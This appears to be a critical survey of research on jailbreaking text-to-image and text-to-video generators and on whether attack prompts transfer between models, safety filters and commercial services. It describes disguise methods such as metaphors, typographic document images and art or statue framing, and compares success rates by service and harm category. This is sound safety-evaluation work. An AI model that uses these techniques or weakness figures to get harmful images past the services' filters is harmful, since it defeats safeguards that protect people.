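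PGJ and DACA use a language model to write readable prompts. About half of these prompts got past the filters, but most of those produced nothing harmful. Of the PGJ prompts that passed both filters, only 2–11% produced a picture that people judged harmful, depending on the generator. The fluent wording helped prompts pass the filters but often lost the forbidden content. ICER partly avoids this by checking each picture and keeping only the rewrites that worked.

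Averaged over the five attacks, SDXL had the lowest human-verified rate of the seven models, at 3.75%, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the highest, at 5%. Jin and colleagues write that both tend to be more vulnerable than newer models, but their figures don't support this for SDXL. With 400 requests, most differences of this size for any one attack could be due to chance.

Together with ICER's replay matrix, these results suggest that safeguards matter more than generators. When Chin and colleagues changed the safeguards on a single generator, transfer rates ranged from 13% to 63%. Jin and colleagues tested different generators with the same safeguards, and each attack's success rate varied by less than five percentage points. But those rates were too low to vary much, and PGJ's highest rate was still more than four times its lowest. Jin and colleagues also report only a total for each generator,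 not which prompts worked on several, so their results can't show whether success on Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts success on FLUX.

Filters also vary widely in how many attacks they catch. Jin and colleagues tested several input filters on a published set of MMA-Diffusion attack prompts. A keyword list caught 13% of the prompts, Microsoft's Azure text moderation 63%, OpenAI's moderation tool 71% and GPT-4o 99%. When filtering finished images, GPT-4o caught 86% of forbidden ones and OpenAI's moderation tool 4%. But GPT-4o also flagged 55% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for OpenAI's tool. A service that needs fewer false alarms would have to let more attack prompts through.

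*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* tested attacks on a simulated image service with several choices of filter. With OpenAI's filters in place, the best of six earlier attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, not far above 8.25%, the highest rate in Jin and colleagues' test. The paper's own attack, which spreads a request over several turns of a conversation, beat the best earlier attack by 20 percentage points.

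### A disguise that survived the move

Some attacks still work when the target has filters. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hide forbidden content behind figurative language, so that neither the words nor their plain meaning looks unsafe. Language models write several candidate prompts for each request. A statistical model then predicts which candidate is most likely to work, based on the images that earlier candidates produced.

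They developed the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by a text classifier and an image filter. Against these filters, the metaphors averaged 81% success and six rival attacks averaged between 4% and 53%, as judged by a language model that can read images. PGJ, one of the six, averaged 5% even though its prompts are readable, so fluency alone was not enough here either.

Zhang and colleagues then sent the finished prompts unchanged to SD3 and FLUX, with the same two filters in front of each. They had 100 requests for each kind of content, and the table shows how many succeeded according to the same judge.

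| Content | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (source) | SD3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 75% | 50% | 43% |
| Violent | 93% | 92% | 89% |
| Disturbing | 82% | 81% | 76% |
| Illegal | 72% | 68% | 70% |

Outside the sexual category, the move cost almost nothing. The figures are success rates on each target, not transfer rates, but they put a floor under the transfer rate. If 93 of 100 violent prompts worked on the source and 92 worked on SD3, at least 85 must have worked on both:

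93 + 92 − 100 = 85

The transfer rate for violence was at least 85 ÷ 93, or 91%. For sexual content, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 33% on SD3 and 24% on FLUX. Sexual content is the only exception to Zhang and colleagues' statement that success stayed above 50% on both targets by both of their measures. Its success rate was 47% on SD3 by their image classifier and 43% on FLUX by their language-model judge.

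Part of the drop for sexual content came from the image filter applied to the output. The share of sexual prompts that returned a picture fell from 99% on the source to about 80% on both targets. The prompts and the text classifier were the same, so the image filter must have blocked the rest, perhaps because the newer generators produced more explicit pictures. The pictures that got through were also judged sexual less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generators differ in how well they infer an implied meaning.

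Luck may also have played a part. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same sexual prompts with different starting noise on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, only some runs on each model produced nudity. Their search stops once an image is close enough to the request, so the source results may include chance successes that would not recur if the prompts were run again.

This is good evidence that fluent prompts can keep working on a different generator when the filters stay the same. It doesn't show how well they would work if the filters changed too, as they usually do when a tester moves from a locally run model to a commercial service. Zhang and colleagues also don't report replay rates for plain prompts or rival attacks, so readers can't calculate the gain over plain prompts.

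Zhang and colleagues attacked DALL·E 3 with a new search rather than reusing earlier prompts. Their metaphors succeeded on 78% of 40 requests, ten from each of four categories. For two rival attacks, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, they report 50% and 55%, where Chin and colleagues found 8% and 9%. With only 40 requests, a measured 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%, so chance can't explain the gap. Differences in the content requested might. If Ring-A-Bell succeeded on just one of the ten sexual requests, it would have needed 19 of the other 30 to reach 50%, which is plausible if DALL·E 3 blocked nudity more strictly than violence. The studies also used different judges and probably tested at different times. Whatever the cause, an attack's success rate on DALL·E 3 is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of content was requested.

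### Old prompt sets on recent models

Researchers often reuse published prompts instead of searching for new ones. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) tests a new concept-erasure method with 1,000 prompts from the MMA-Diffusion collection and three sets from Ring-A-Bell. As a result of such reuse, attacks written for early versions of Stable Diffusion have become a standard test for much newer generators.

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three fixed prompt collections on four recent open generators without added safeguards: FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. They made ten pictures per prompt. The first number in the table is the percentage of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture, and the second is the percentage of all pictures that were unsafe.

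| Prompt set | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | PixArt | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (4,703 prompts) | 54 / 25 | 78 / 46 | 66 / 43 | 76 / 42 |
| MMA (1,000) | 46 / 15 | 64 / 23 | 51 / 22 | 70 / 26 |
| MM-SafetyBench (1,680) | 43 / 13 | 66 / 27 | 61 / 34 | 86 / 37 |

Xue and colleagues call all of these jailbreak prompts, but most are probably not disguised. Chin and colleagues took their original requests from I2P, and ICER then had to rewrite them. The entries that Xue and colleagues used from the MMA collection are labelled "target_prompt" and appear to be the plain requests that the attack starts from, not the tuned strings. If so, the table is weak evidence on whether attacks transfer. It is more useful as a rough measure of how well plain prompts work on unfiltered open models, the baseline missing from ICER's comparison.

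The any-of-ten figures substantially overstate how often the models produced unsafe pictures. Xue and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. Jin and colleagues tested one of these classifiers, Q16, and found that it wrongly flagged 6.35% of harmless pictures. If its errors were independent, ten harmless pictures would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, which is about as high as FLUX's rates. Errors probably cluster on certain prompts, so the real inflation should be smaller, but the per-picture rates are safer to use. Another sign of excessive flagging is that 88% of the "legal opinion" prompts given to Qwen-Image produced at least one picture that counted as unsafe.

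Many I2P prompts also contain no request for anything forbidden. Jin and colleagues had people relabel the collection. The labelers classed 36.3% of it as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright problems, a category missing from the original labels. They placed only 122 of the 4,703 prompts in the sexual category. Chin and colleagues drew 854 nudity candidates from the same collection, using a nudity score in the dataset. Many of those candidates may therefore have been innocent wording that happened to produce nudity on an older model. Rewriting such a prompt until it produces nudity is a different task from disguising an open request for nudity.

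With these cautions, the MMA results can serve as a baseline for the replay on FLUX. On plain sexual requests, 15% of FLUX's pictures were unsafe, and 46% of prompts gave at least one unsafe picture in ten attempts. With three pictures per prompt, the number Chin and colleagues normally use, the rate for plain requests would fall between those figures. ICER and Ring-A-Bell reached 100% on FLUX, so their prompts appear to add at least 54 points. MMA-Diffusion's tuned strings reached 60%, a gain of 14 to 45 points. The same strings reached 55% on SD3, but they may have added nothing, since the range for plain requests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is 23–64%.

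The comparison is crude because the requests, judges and model versions differ. Xue and colleagues also generated FLUX's images at a quarter of the area of Stable Diffusion 3.5's, at least for the I2P tests, which might have made FLUX look safer than it is. Still, the comparison suggests that the near-perfect scores on open models did not come only from unfiltered generators drawing whatever they were asked to. Ring-A-Bell's strings seem to make a generator much more likely to produce nudity than an open request does, yet they fail on commercial services.

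A fresh Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded less often on recent models than the old prompts did. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapted the method to new targets instead of reusing its prompts. The adapted attack succeeded 58% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 56% on Infinity-8B, which predicts a picture piece by piece rather than removing noise, and less often on FLUX. A fresh attack would be expected to do better than a replay, so selection is again the likely explanation. Chin and colleagues replayed only 61 of the 95 prompts in Ring-A-Bell's published nudity set.

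Two other methods automate the writing of attack prompts. *GenBreak* (2025) trains a language model on known attacks, then rewards it for prompts that pass the filters and produce harmful pictures. It reports "strong transferability" of its prompts between image generators. *DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the distribution of prompts that make a system fail, to find a wide variety of them. Such a method could transfer through its prompts or through the trained model that writes them, but a replay would test only the prompts.

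### Moving the safeguard to a newer generator

The ICER matrix covers safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the same safeguards can behave differently on other models. ESD cut ICER's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 84% to 49%. When Chin and colleagues added ESD to newer models, the rate fell only from 84% to 68% on SDXL and from 96% to 82% on FLUX. They used fewer requests and a shorter search for the newer models, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but most attacks still succeeded on both.

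Xue and colleagues found something similar with SAFREE, another safeguard that ICER attacked. They adapted it to the newer generators and ran the I2P prompts again. The share of unsafe pictures fell from 46% to 37% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but rose from 25% to 30% on FLUX. A tester who knows how well a prompt does against SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore can't assume much about how well SAFREE works on FLUX, and the prompt itself may not work there.

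### Which results can still be checked

The tests on open models should remain repeatable because the weights of a downloaded model don't change, even though Stability AI has followed SD3 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and few people would now choose Stable Diffusion 1.4 for new work. Chin and colleagues have released their code and offer their attack prompts to researchers on request, so others could rerun the tests on SDXL, SD3 and FLUX and add plain prompts and filters.

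The commercial results are harder to check. Microsoft has withdrawn OpenAI's DALL·E 3 from its cloud service, and OpenAI's newer image systems use different generators and safeguards. For Midjourney, Chin and colleagues cite only the company's 2023 website, which doesn't identify the version they tested. Someone could send the same 128 prompts to today's services, but a low score would not show that the original figures were wrong, and a high score would not establish what happened to the 24 missing prompts.

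## Do attacks carry over between commercial image services?

ICER and six rival methods all did much worse on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney than on open models. A prompt that works on one commercial service has already passed that company's filters, so it might be more likely to pass another company's. Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TY=>0* on every pairing of four services: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite.

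### Replaying prompts between four services

Xie and colleagues' attack, TYPO, asks for a picture of a document and disguises the harmful text it should contain. The requests come from AdvBench, a collection made for testing language models, so they are for harmful instructions and abusive statements, not nudity or gore. For each request, a search tries different disguises on one service until one works. Xie and colleagues then sent the finished prompts unchanged to the other three services. GPT-5 scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how severe and usable the harmful content was, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. Manual review agreed with GPT-5 in more than 95% of cases.

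The first four rows show the percentage of replayed prompts that succeeded. The last two show how plain requests and a fresh TYPO attack did on each service.

| Prompts found on | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Qwen-Image-2 | Seedream 5.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | – | 81 | 73 | 76 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 66 | – | 81 | 74 |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 68 | 76 | – | 83 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 57 | 72 | 78 | – |
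| Plain requests | 0 | 12 | 10 | 29 |
| Fresh attack | 95 | 96 | 93 | 91 |

All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests 100 requests. The replay apparently covered all 100, including the few that had failed on the source, because no whole number out of GPT-Image-2's 95 successes gives exactly 81.0%, 76.0% or 73.0%. The table therefore shows success rates on each target rather than transfer rates, but we can estimate the transfer rates within a narrow range, as we could for Zhang and colleagues' metaphor prompts. The transfer rate from GPT-Image-2 to Nano Banana Pro is between 80% (76 of 95) and 85% (81 of 95). The lowest, from Seedream to GPT-Image-2, is between 53% and 63%.

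There is little sign that prompts developed against a stricter service transfer better. Xie and colleagues point out that prompts from GPT-Image-2, the hardest target, succeeded more than 70% of the time on every other service. But prompts from every source exceeded 70% on those three services, and only prompts from the other sources were also tested for transfer to GPT-Image-2. Compared with prompts from other sources, those from GPT-Image-2 did best on Nano Banana Pro but worst on Qwen-Image-2.

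The gain over plain requests was 57–68 points on GPT-Image-2 and 45–54 points on Seedream, with the other two services in between or slightly higher. These gains may be too high, because the plain prompts were AdvBench's original requests, which ask a chatbot for text. A fairer baseline would openly ask for a picture containing the harmful text. Xie and colleagues tried something close to this with 400 requests to another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It complied 43.8 percentage points more often when asked for an image than when asked for text, so it must have accepted at least that share of the image requests. However, Xie and colleagues would count a picture that merely displayed the words of the request as compliance, while GPT-5 might not have scored it as harmful.

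### Did success on the first service help?

A prompt that succeeded on Seedream might work on GPT-Image-2 simply because most prompts of this kind do. Xie and colleagues also ran TYPO without its search, so it didn't revise prompts after failures. On GPT-Image-2, these unrevised prompts succeeded on 62% of requests, compared with 57%, 66% and 68% for prompts tuned on other services. Tuning on another service therefore seems to have added little or nothing, although with so few requests the comparison could have missed an advantage of about ten points. Tuning on GPT-Image-2 itself raised the rate to 95%.

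This weakens the case for using one service to test another. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that prompts tuned on one image model succeeded more than half the time on another, and argues that testers could therefore probe a closed system by attacking a more accessible one. But that result supports the argument only if untuned prompts from the same method do clearly worse on the second model. *PAST2HARM* also describes its transfer test as the first for image generators, but Chin and colleagues published one in 2024.

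The fresh attacks are more informative about whether the services share a weakness. If Xie and colleagues used the same 100 requests throughout, at least 75 of them eventually worked on all four services:

95 + 96 + 93 + 91 − 300 = 75

The replay table doesn't show how many individual prompts worked on every service. Of the 100 prompts from GPT-Image-2, anywhere from 30 to 73 could have worked on all three others.

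*Reading Between the Pixels* reported the same weakness in April 2026, a few months before Xie and colleagues called it previously unreported. Its attack also hides harmful writing in innocent-looking scenes, and it revises the prompt based on each picture generated. It averaged 66% success when re-run on seven commercial and open models, compared with 35% for the strongest earlier attack.

The services ranked in a different order under other attacks. On StrongREJECT, a second collection of requests, plain prompts never worked on GPT-Image-2 but worked 34% of the time on Seedream, the most permissive service. When Xie and colleagues re-ran Zhang and colleagues' metaphor attack, the order reversed. The attack succeeded on 45% of requests on GPT-Image-2 but only 22% on Seedream, where it did worse than plain prompts. Perhaps the metaphors hid the request so well that Seedream often drew something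 harmless.

### Sending a prompt back to the same service

Xie and colleagues' replay table omits one useful test, re-sending each successful prompt to the service where it worked. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* with an attack called CRACK, in which one language model rewrites a request, a second predicts which kind of filter would catch it, and a third judges whether the new version is an improvement. They ran CRACK separately on each target system, then re-sent the prompts that had worked.

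On DALL·E 3, only 22–25% of these prompts worked again, depending on the set of requests. For six older attacks, 2–20% did. A prompt that fails on a second service might therefore also have failed if rerun on the first. By this standard, ICER's 36% on DALL·E 3 was high for prompts that came from another model.

Between 62% and nearly 100% of CRACK's prompts worked again on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with added filters. Wen and colleagues explain that a text filter returns the same result for a prompt each time, whereas an image filter checks a newly generated picture. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriter adds further variation.

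Classification errors may also have contributed. Wen and colleagues judged the images with two automatic classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet. If Q16 wrongly flags a harmless image and doesn't flag the next one, a prompt that never worked appears to have stopped working.

### Simple disguises that anyone could write

TYPO and CRACK both use language models to write and revise prompts. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, studied disguises that an ordinary user could write by hand. They sorted these disguises into five types, such as presenting forbidden content as art or as educational material, and tried each type 150 times on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen.

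Success rates were similar across the services. Averaged over the five types of disguise, they ranged from 58% on Qwen to 63% on Grok. For any single type, the services differed by less than ten points, and even the largest difference could be due to chance. The type of disguise mattered more. The most successful type, which describes the subject as an object made of some harmless material, worked 69–74% of the time, while a type that relies on fashion and lifestyle scenes worked 49–54%.

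Mustafa and colleagues tried the same types of attack on each service, but they used various prompts for each type and don't say that every service received the same ones. They also give no plain-prompt success rate for the commercial services, so it is unknown how much the attacks improved on plain prompts. Four of their twenty success rates, such as 62.33%, don't correspond to any whole number of successes out of 150. The 74.47% in their abstract comes from a separate test on Stable Diffusion.

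The study's definition of "unsafe" may explain part of the high success rates. Some services may allow a nude statue, for instance, even if they forbid a nude person. The five types of disguise seem to work on all four services, but the percentages may overstate how often the disguises produced pictures that the companies forbid.

### How the services differ by type of harm

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard and found much lower success rates and larger differences. RISE searches for strategies, which are general instructions that a language model can follow to write many different prompts. It then applies the five best strategies, unchanged, to new scenes. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the whole process separately on each service. They made three pictures per prompt and counted a success if any of them broke the rule.

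For nudity, people confirmed every success. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the other categories, and Kharlapenko and colleagues then multiplied each success rate by the share of Gemini's flagged pictures that people confirmed in a sample. On Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini counted 54.9% of the graphic violence prompts as successful, but people confirmed only 38% of the sampled pictures it had flagged, so the adjusted rate was 20.9%.

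| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

DALL·E 3 had the highest success rate for nudity and by far the lowest for self-injury. Testing self-injury only on DALL·E 3 would have given no indication of the 47% rate on Nano Banana 2. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate of the three for nudity, but its rate for hate was more than nine times its rate for nudity. Together with TYPO's 95% on the same model, this suggests that a single success rate for GPT-Image-2 would mean very little.

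Some of the smaller differences may not be real. People often disagreed about pictures outside the nudity category, and the estimates for hate and suicide on the two newer services come from one person's labels. For self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, Kharlapenko and colleagues switched from their usual language model to another because it had found too few violations. That switch should have raised DALL·E 3's rates, so it can't explain why they were so low.

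They also attacked Leonardo.ai, but only with nudity requests and only in the search stage. 40.1% of prompts produced a picture that people confirmed as a violation, compared with 1.5–5.7% on the other three services at the same stage. So even for one category, success rates on commercial services can differ by a factor of more than twenty.

A commercial test of implicit attacks, which use harmless-looking prompts to produce harmful pictures, also found large differences between categories. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) present ADVPIE, a method that starts with innocent prompts and revises them over 20 rounds. They re-ran it on four open models and one commercial service, the Stable Diffusion API, which has its own moderation. According to one judge, Google's Gemma model, success on the API was 77% for hate,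 58% for spam and only 15.5% for sexual content. The spam result may not show a moderation failure, because a picture full of advertisements may not break the service's rules.

ADVPIE's success rate was slightly lower on a moderated commercial API than on the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It fell from 58% to 50% with Gemma as the judge, and by about seven points with LLaVA Guard. The tests don't establish which generator the API used, so the difference may not come only from its filters.

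### The judge can change the ranking

Ma and colleagues' overall attack success rate on the API depends mostly on the judge. It is 50% with Gemma, 38% with LLaVA Guard and just over 1% with Google's SafeSearch filter. SafeSearch covers fewer kinds of harm, which explains part of the gap. In a separate check on the open models, three people reviewed prompts and pictures from ADVPIE. At least one reviewer saw a successful attack in 34–37% of cases, but all three did in only 1.5–3%.

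An automatic judge can also bias comparisons between services. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels on about 1,300 pictures. NudeNet caught 55% of the nude pictures from Leonardo.ai but only 8% of those from DALL·E 3. If both services produced nudity equally often, a study that relied on NudeNet would find about seven times as much of it from Leonardo.ai, before counting false alarms. Q16 wrongly flagged many DALL·E 3 pictures, and people confirmed only 27% of those it flagged for nudity.

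Kharlapenko and colleagues blame such judges for many of the high success rates that earlier studies reported on DALL·E 3. When they re-ran three older attacks on DALL·E 3, including SneakyPrompt and PGJ, human reviewers confirmed no successes. The same attacks had nearly matched their published results on open models, so errors in reproducing the methods are unlikely to explain the failures.

But results can disagree even when studies use the same judge. Wen and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt, which replaces words in a prompt by trial and error, on DALL·E 3, and it succeeded on 21% of the requests in the NSFW-200 set. Kharlapenko and colleagues got 0% with the same attack, service, requests and detector (NudeNet). OpenAI may have tightened its filters between the two tests, or the researchers may have set up the attack or the detector differently. Either way, the 21-point difference between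 these two tests of one service is as large as many of those that studies report between services.

### What happens when the filters change

Commercial services don't let testers swap filters, so researchers have used open models to test what a change of filter does. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two attack models against the open generator FLUX.2 with a lenient setting of OpenAI's moderation. On that setting, 13.0% and 8.3% of the resulting pictures were violations. When they made the moderation much stricter but kept the same generator, both rates fell to zero. Training directly against the strict setting didn't work, because it produced too few successes to learn from.

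A similar drop occurred with commercial services. Kharlapenko and colleagues replayed 2,048 published prompts from DREAM on DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2. The prompts came from tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, half with a text filter and half with an image filter. By Gemini's count, about 16 prompts (0.8%) worked on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2.

This contrasts with *GenBreak*, which attributes its success on commercial services to training against open models protected by filters. It sent each service 100 randomly chosen prompts per type of harm and allowed one attempt each, a stricter test than most. However, DREAM's prompts had also faced filters, and almost none still worked after transfer. Developing an attack against one filter is evidently not enough for it to transfer if the next filter is much stricter or checks for something else.

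Wen and colleagues tested attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five different kinds of filter, one at a time. SneakyPrompt's success on NSFW-200 ranged from 34% against a filter that compares the prompt with the picture to 86% against one that checks only the picture. CRACK chooses its disguise according to which filter seems to be blocking it, and its success ranged from 74% to 94% (the paper's text gives figures ten points lower for two of the filters). CRACK's success fell to 39% on DALL·E 3, where the filters were unknown.

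Individual disguises also worked better against some types of filter than others. One that spreads the request over a longer chain of reasoning succeeded 71% of the time against a text filter but 56% against an image filter, because the generator still drew something explicit. A tester who knew only the first result would overestimate how well the disguise works on a service that relies on checking images.

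Adding filters also leaves fewer prompts that could work on every service. Wen and colleagues generated 10,000 random rewordings of forbidden requests and counted those that passed every filter and still produced a picture close enough to the prompt. With a text filter alone, 12.3% qualified. Adding an image filter reduced this to 2.7%, and adding a third filter that compares the text with the image reduced it to 0.4%.

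## Do attacks made for image generators work on video generators?

Researchers have tried image attacks on video generators in three ways. Some reused existing attack prompts. Others used an image attack's method to write new prompts without using any videos, and at least one team seems to have let the method learn from the videos. The last approach has done best compared with plain prompts, but the studies also differ in their filters, judges and baselines.

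### Four systems with different filters

Miao and colleagues published the first test in 2024, in an early version of *T2VSafetyBench*, using three attacks designed for image generators. Ring-A-Bell and the Jailbreaking Prompt Attack (JPA) both measure how a text encoder's output changes when a forbidden concept is added to a prompt, then search for a string that produces the same change. Black-box Stealthy Prompt Attacks (BSPA) uses a language model to rewrite the request and scores each version with a text filter and an image filter. For comparison, Miao and colleagues also tested plain prompts written by GPT-4.

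All the prompts asked for sexual content. The table shows how many produced a video that GPT-4 judged unsafe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The counts are inferred from the paper's percentages.

| | Pika | Gen2 | Stable Video Diffusion | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Input only | Output only | Input and output | None |
| Plain prompts | 1 of 16 (1–28%) | 0 of 16 (0–19%) | 0 of 16 (0–19%) | 13 of 16 (57–93%) |
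| Ring-A-Bell | 6 of 13 (23–71%) | 0 of 13 (0–23%) | 0 of 13 (0–23%) | 5 of 13 (18–64%) |
| JPA | 4 of 14 (12–55%) | 1 of 14 (1–31%) | 1 of 14 (1–31%) | 4 of 14 (12–55%) |
| BSPA | 8 of 16 (28–72%) | 0 of 16 (0–19%) | 0 of 16 (0–19%) | 6 of 16 (18–61%) |

Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate on Pika from 6% to 46%, left Gen2 and Stable Video Diffusion at zero, and lowered Open-Sora's rate from 81% to 38%. These results make sense once the success rate is split into three parts:

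success rate = share of prompts that pass the input filter × share of those that produce an unsafe video × share of those videos that pass the output filter

Open-Sora had no filters, so the attacks could only change how often the generator produced unsafe content, and all three at least halved that rate. On Pika, the input filter probably stopped most of the plain prompts, and the attacks gained more by getting past it than they lost in the generator. Gen2 and Stable Video Diffusion checked the finished video, so disguising the prompt made little difference.

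Open-Sora's result is the clearest sign that the attacks lost effectiveness when moved from image to video generators. Ring-A-Bell's prompts had produced nudity almost every time on unfiltered image generators. Miao and colleagues attribute the Open-Sora result to the gibberish in the Ring-A-Bell and JPA prompts, which the model could not interpret. But BSPA did no better on Open-Sora, even though a language model writes its prompts.

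With so few prompts, even the large differences are uncertain. By GPT-4's count, chance would produce a gap as large as Ring-A-Bell's gain on Pika, or its loss on Open-Sora, about 3% of the time. Human volunteers counted only 4 successes for Ring-A-Bell on Pika, where GPT-4 counted 6. On Open-Sora, the volunteers counted 12 successes for plain prompts and 6 for Ring-A-Bell. By their counts, chance would produce a gap as large as each of these about 14% of the time.

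The 6% baseline on Pika may also be too low. Across all the sexual prompts in the benchmark, which include some attack prompts, Pika's rate was 22%. Against that baseline, Ring-A-Bell's gain would be 24 points rather than 40.

The zero rates for Gen2 and Stable Video Diffusion are more reliable. The volunteers found no unsafe videos from the 43 attack prompts on either system, so the true rate for each is probably below about 8%. In the full set of sexual prompts, GPT-4 flagged 0.4% of Gen2's videos and 0.1% of Stable Video Diffusion's. But when the prompts asked for violence, GPT-4 judged 64% of Gen2's videos unsafe.

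Miao and colleagues compared the attacks only on sexual content. The published version of the benchmark covers nine systems and contains 5,151 prompts, 752 of which are attack prompts, but its main text no longer compares attack methods.

### Seven hundred prompts on four commercial services

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Two Frames Matter*, with 50 plain prompts for each of 14 kinds of content. They attacked Pixverse, Hailuo, Kling and Seedance with two attacks designed for image generators, Ring-A-Bell and DACA. DACA uses language models to replace parts of a request and put it back together. They also used two attacks designed for video: VEIL, which hides the request among harmless-looking cues, and their own temporal attack, TFM. The table shows success rates averaged over the four services.

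| Content | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | DACA | VEIL | TFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 2.0% | 9.5% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 19.0% |
| Public figures | 8.0% | 15.5% | 18.5% | 24.5% | 34.0% |
| Pornography | 22.5% | 34.5% | 24.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Gore | 44.0% | 29.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% | 74.0% |
| Violence | 64.0% | 28.0% | 45.5% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| Illegal activities | 67.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
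| All 14 categories | 32.5% | 20.5% | 30.0% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

On average, the image attacks did worse than plain prompts. Chance could explain the small gap for DACA, but Ring-A-Bell was 12 points lower. The last row uses the averages that Chen and colleagues report. Their results by category imply averages for TFM two or three points higher on Kling and Seedance, which would not change the order.

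Ring-A-Bell's effect depended on the content. On pornography, it scored 14 to 20 points higher than plain prompts on three services and 4 points lower on Seedance. On violence, it scored 24 to 48 points lower on all four. Testing only one of these categories would therefore give a misleading picture of whether Ring-A-Bell transfers to video.

DACA's results were even more regular. It beat plain prompts in the six categories where plain prompts had the lowest average success rates (25.5% or less) and lost in the other eight. This is partly unavoidable, because an attack can hardly do worse than a 2% baseline and has less room to improve on a 67% one. But it also fits the three-part formula. If a system already produces most of the violence that people request, disguising a request can overcome few refusals and may still remove some of the violence.

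On the video services, plain requests for pornography succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for Ring-A-Bell. Without that baseline, the image attacks would look more successful on video than on images, because 34.5% is several times the 8% and 3% that Chin and colleagues measured for nudity on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney.

The copyright results are the least trustworthy. Plain copyright prompts succeeded on 4% of attempts on Kling. *T2VSafetyBench* reports much higher rates for an earlier version of Kling, with GPT-4o rating 86% of its copyright videos unsafe and volunteers rating 38% unsafe. The prompts and the versions of Kling differed, but the gap is so large that the judges probably also defined copyright violations differently.

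### What the filters on the four services explain

Ring-A-Bell averaged 15% on both Pixverse and Seedance, which have input filters, but 28% on Hailuo and 24% on Kling, which check only the video. Plain prompts varied less, from 28% on Pixverse to 35% on Kling. This pattern is consistent with input filters easily recognising unreadable strings, but four services are too few to rule out other causes.

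The pornography results are harder to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' list of filters. If Hailuo and Kling don't check prompts, rewording a request should help only if it changes the video. But plain prompts succeeded 22% of the time on both services, Ring-A-Bell 40% and 42%, and VEIL 94% and 88%. The services may check prompts in some way, or the attack prompts may have produced milder videos that the services allowed but GPT-4o still flagged. Knowing how many prompts each service refused would help to distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report this.

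The paper's formula for an attack's success multiplies the chance of passing the input filter by the chance of passing the output filter. It leaves out the chance that the generator produces anything harmful, which is what dropped when the attacks were used on Open-Sora. A disguised prompt can therefore score well and still produce a harmless video.

VEIL and TFM did much better than the image attacks, but not necessarily because they use features of video. Chen and colleagues removed each part of TFM in turn and tested 25 prompts per category. When they removed the softened wording, the success rate on pornography prompts dropped from 91% to 33%. Image attacks can soften wording too, so a better image attack might have done far better than Ring-A-Bell or DACA. The temporal part mattered most for harmful sequences of actions, where removing it lowered the success rate from 63% to 21%.

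Chen and colleagues also tested adding a description of a moment in the middle of the clip. Average success was 31.5%, about the same as for plain prompts. They argue that the added description leaves the generator less to fill in. But it also gives an input filter more text to check, and they don't make clear whether they softened the wording in this version, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of leaving that moment out.

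### When the method can learn from the results

Image methods did better when He and colleagues adapted two automated ones, FLIRT and ART, to video for comparison with TEAR, their temporal attack. FLIRT has a language model write prompts and learn from earlier results, while ART looks for harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. The published account doesn't describe every change, but adapting a feedback method to video presumably meant giving it feedback from videos, which would mean the attack was re-run on video.

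He and colleagues started from 390 harmful requests in six categories, drawn mostly from *T2VSafetyBench*, and compared the methods with fixed prompts from that benchmark. GPT-4o judged the videos. The last column shows how many prompts passed each of three text filters, which they tested separately.

| Prompts | Unsafe videos from HunyuanVideo | Unsafe videos from Wan 2.2 | Prompts that pass a text filter |
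|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark prompts | 40.8% | 37.2% | 51–54% |
| ART | 52.6% | 49.7% | 92–93% |
| FLIRT | 57.2% | 56.4% | 49–52% |

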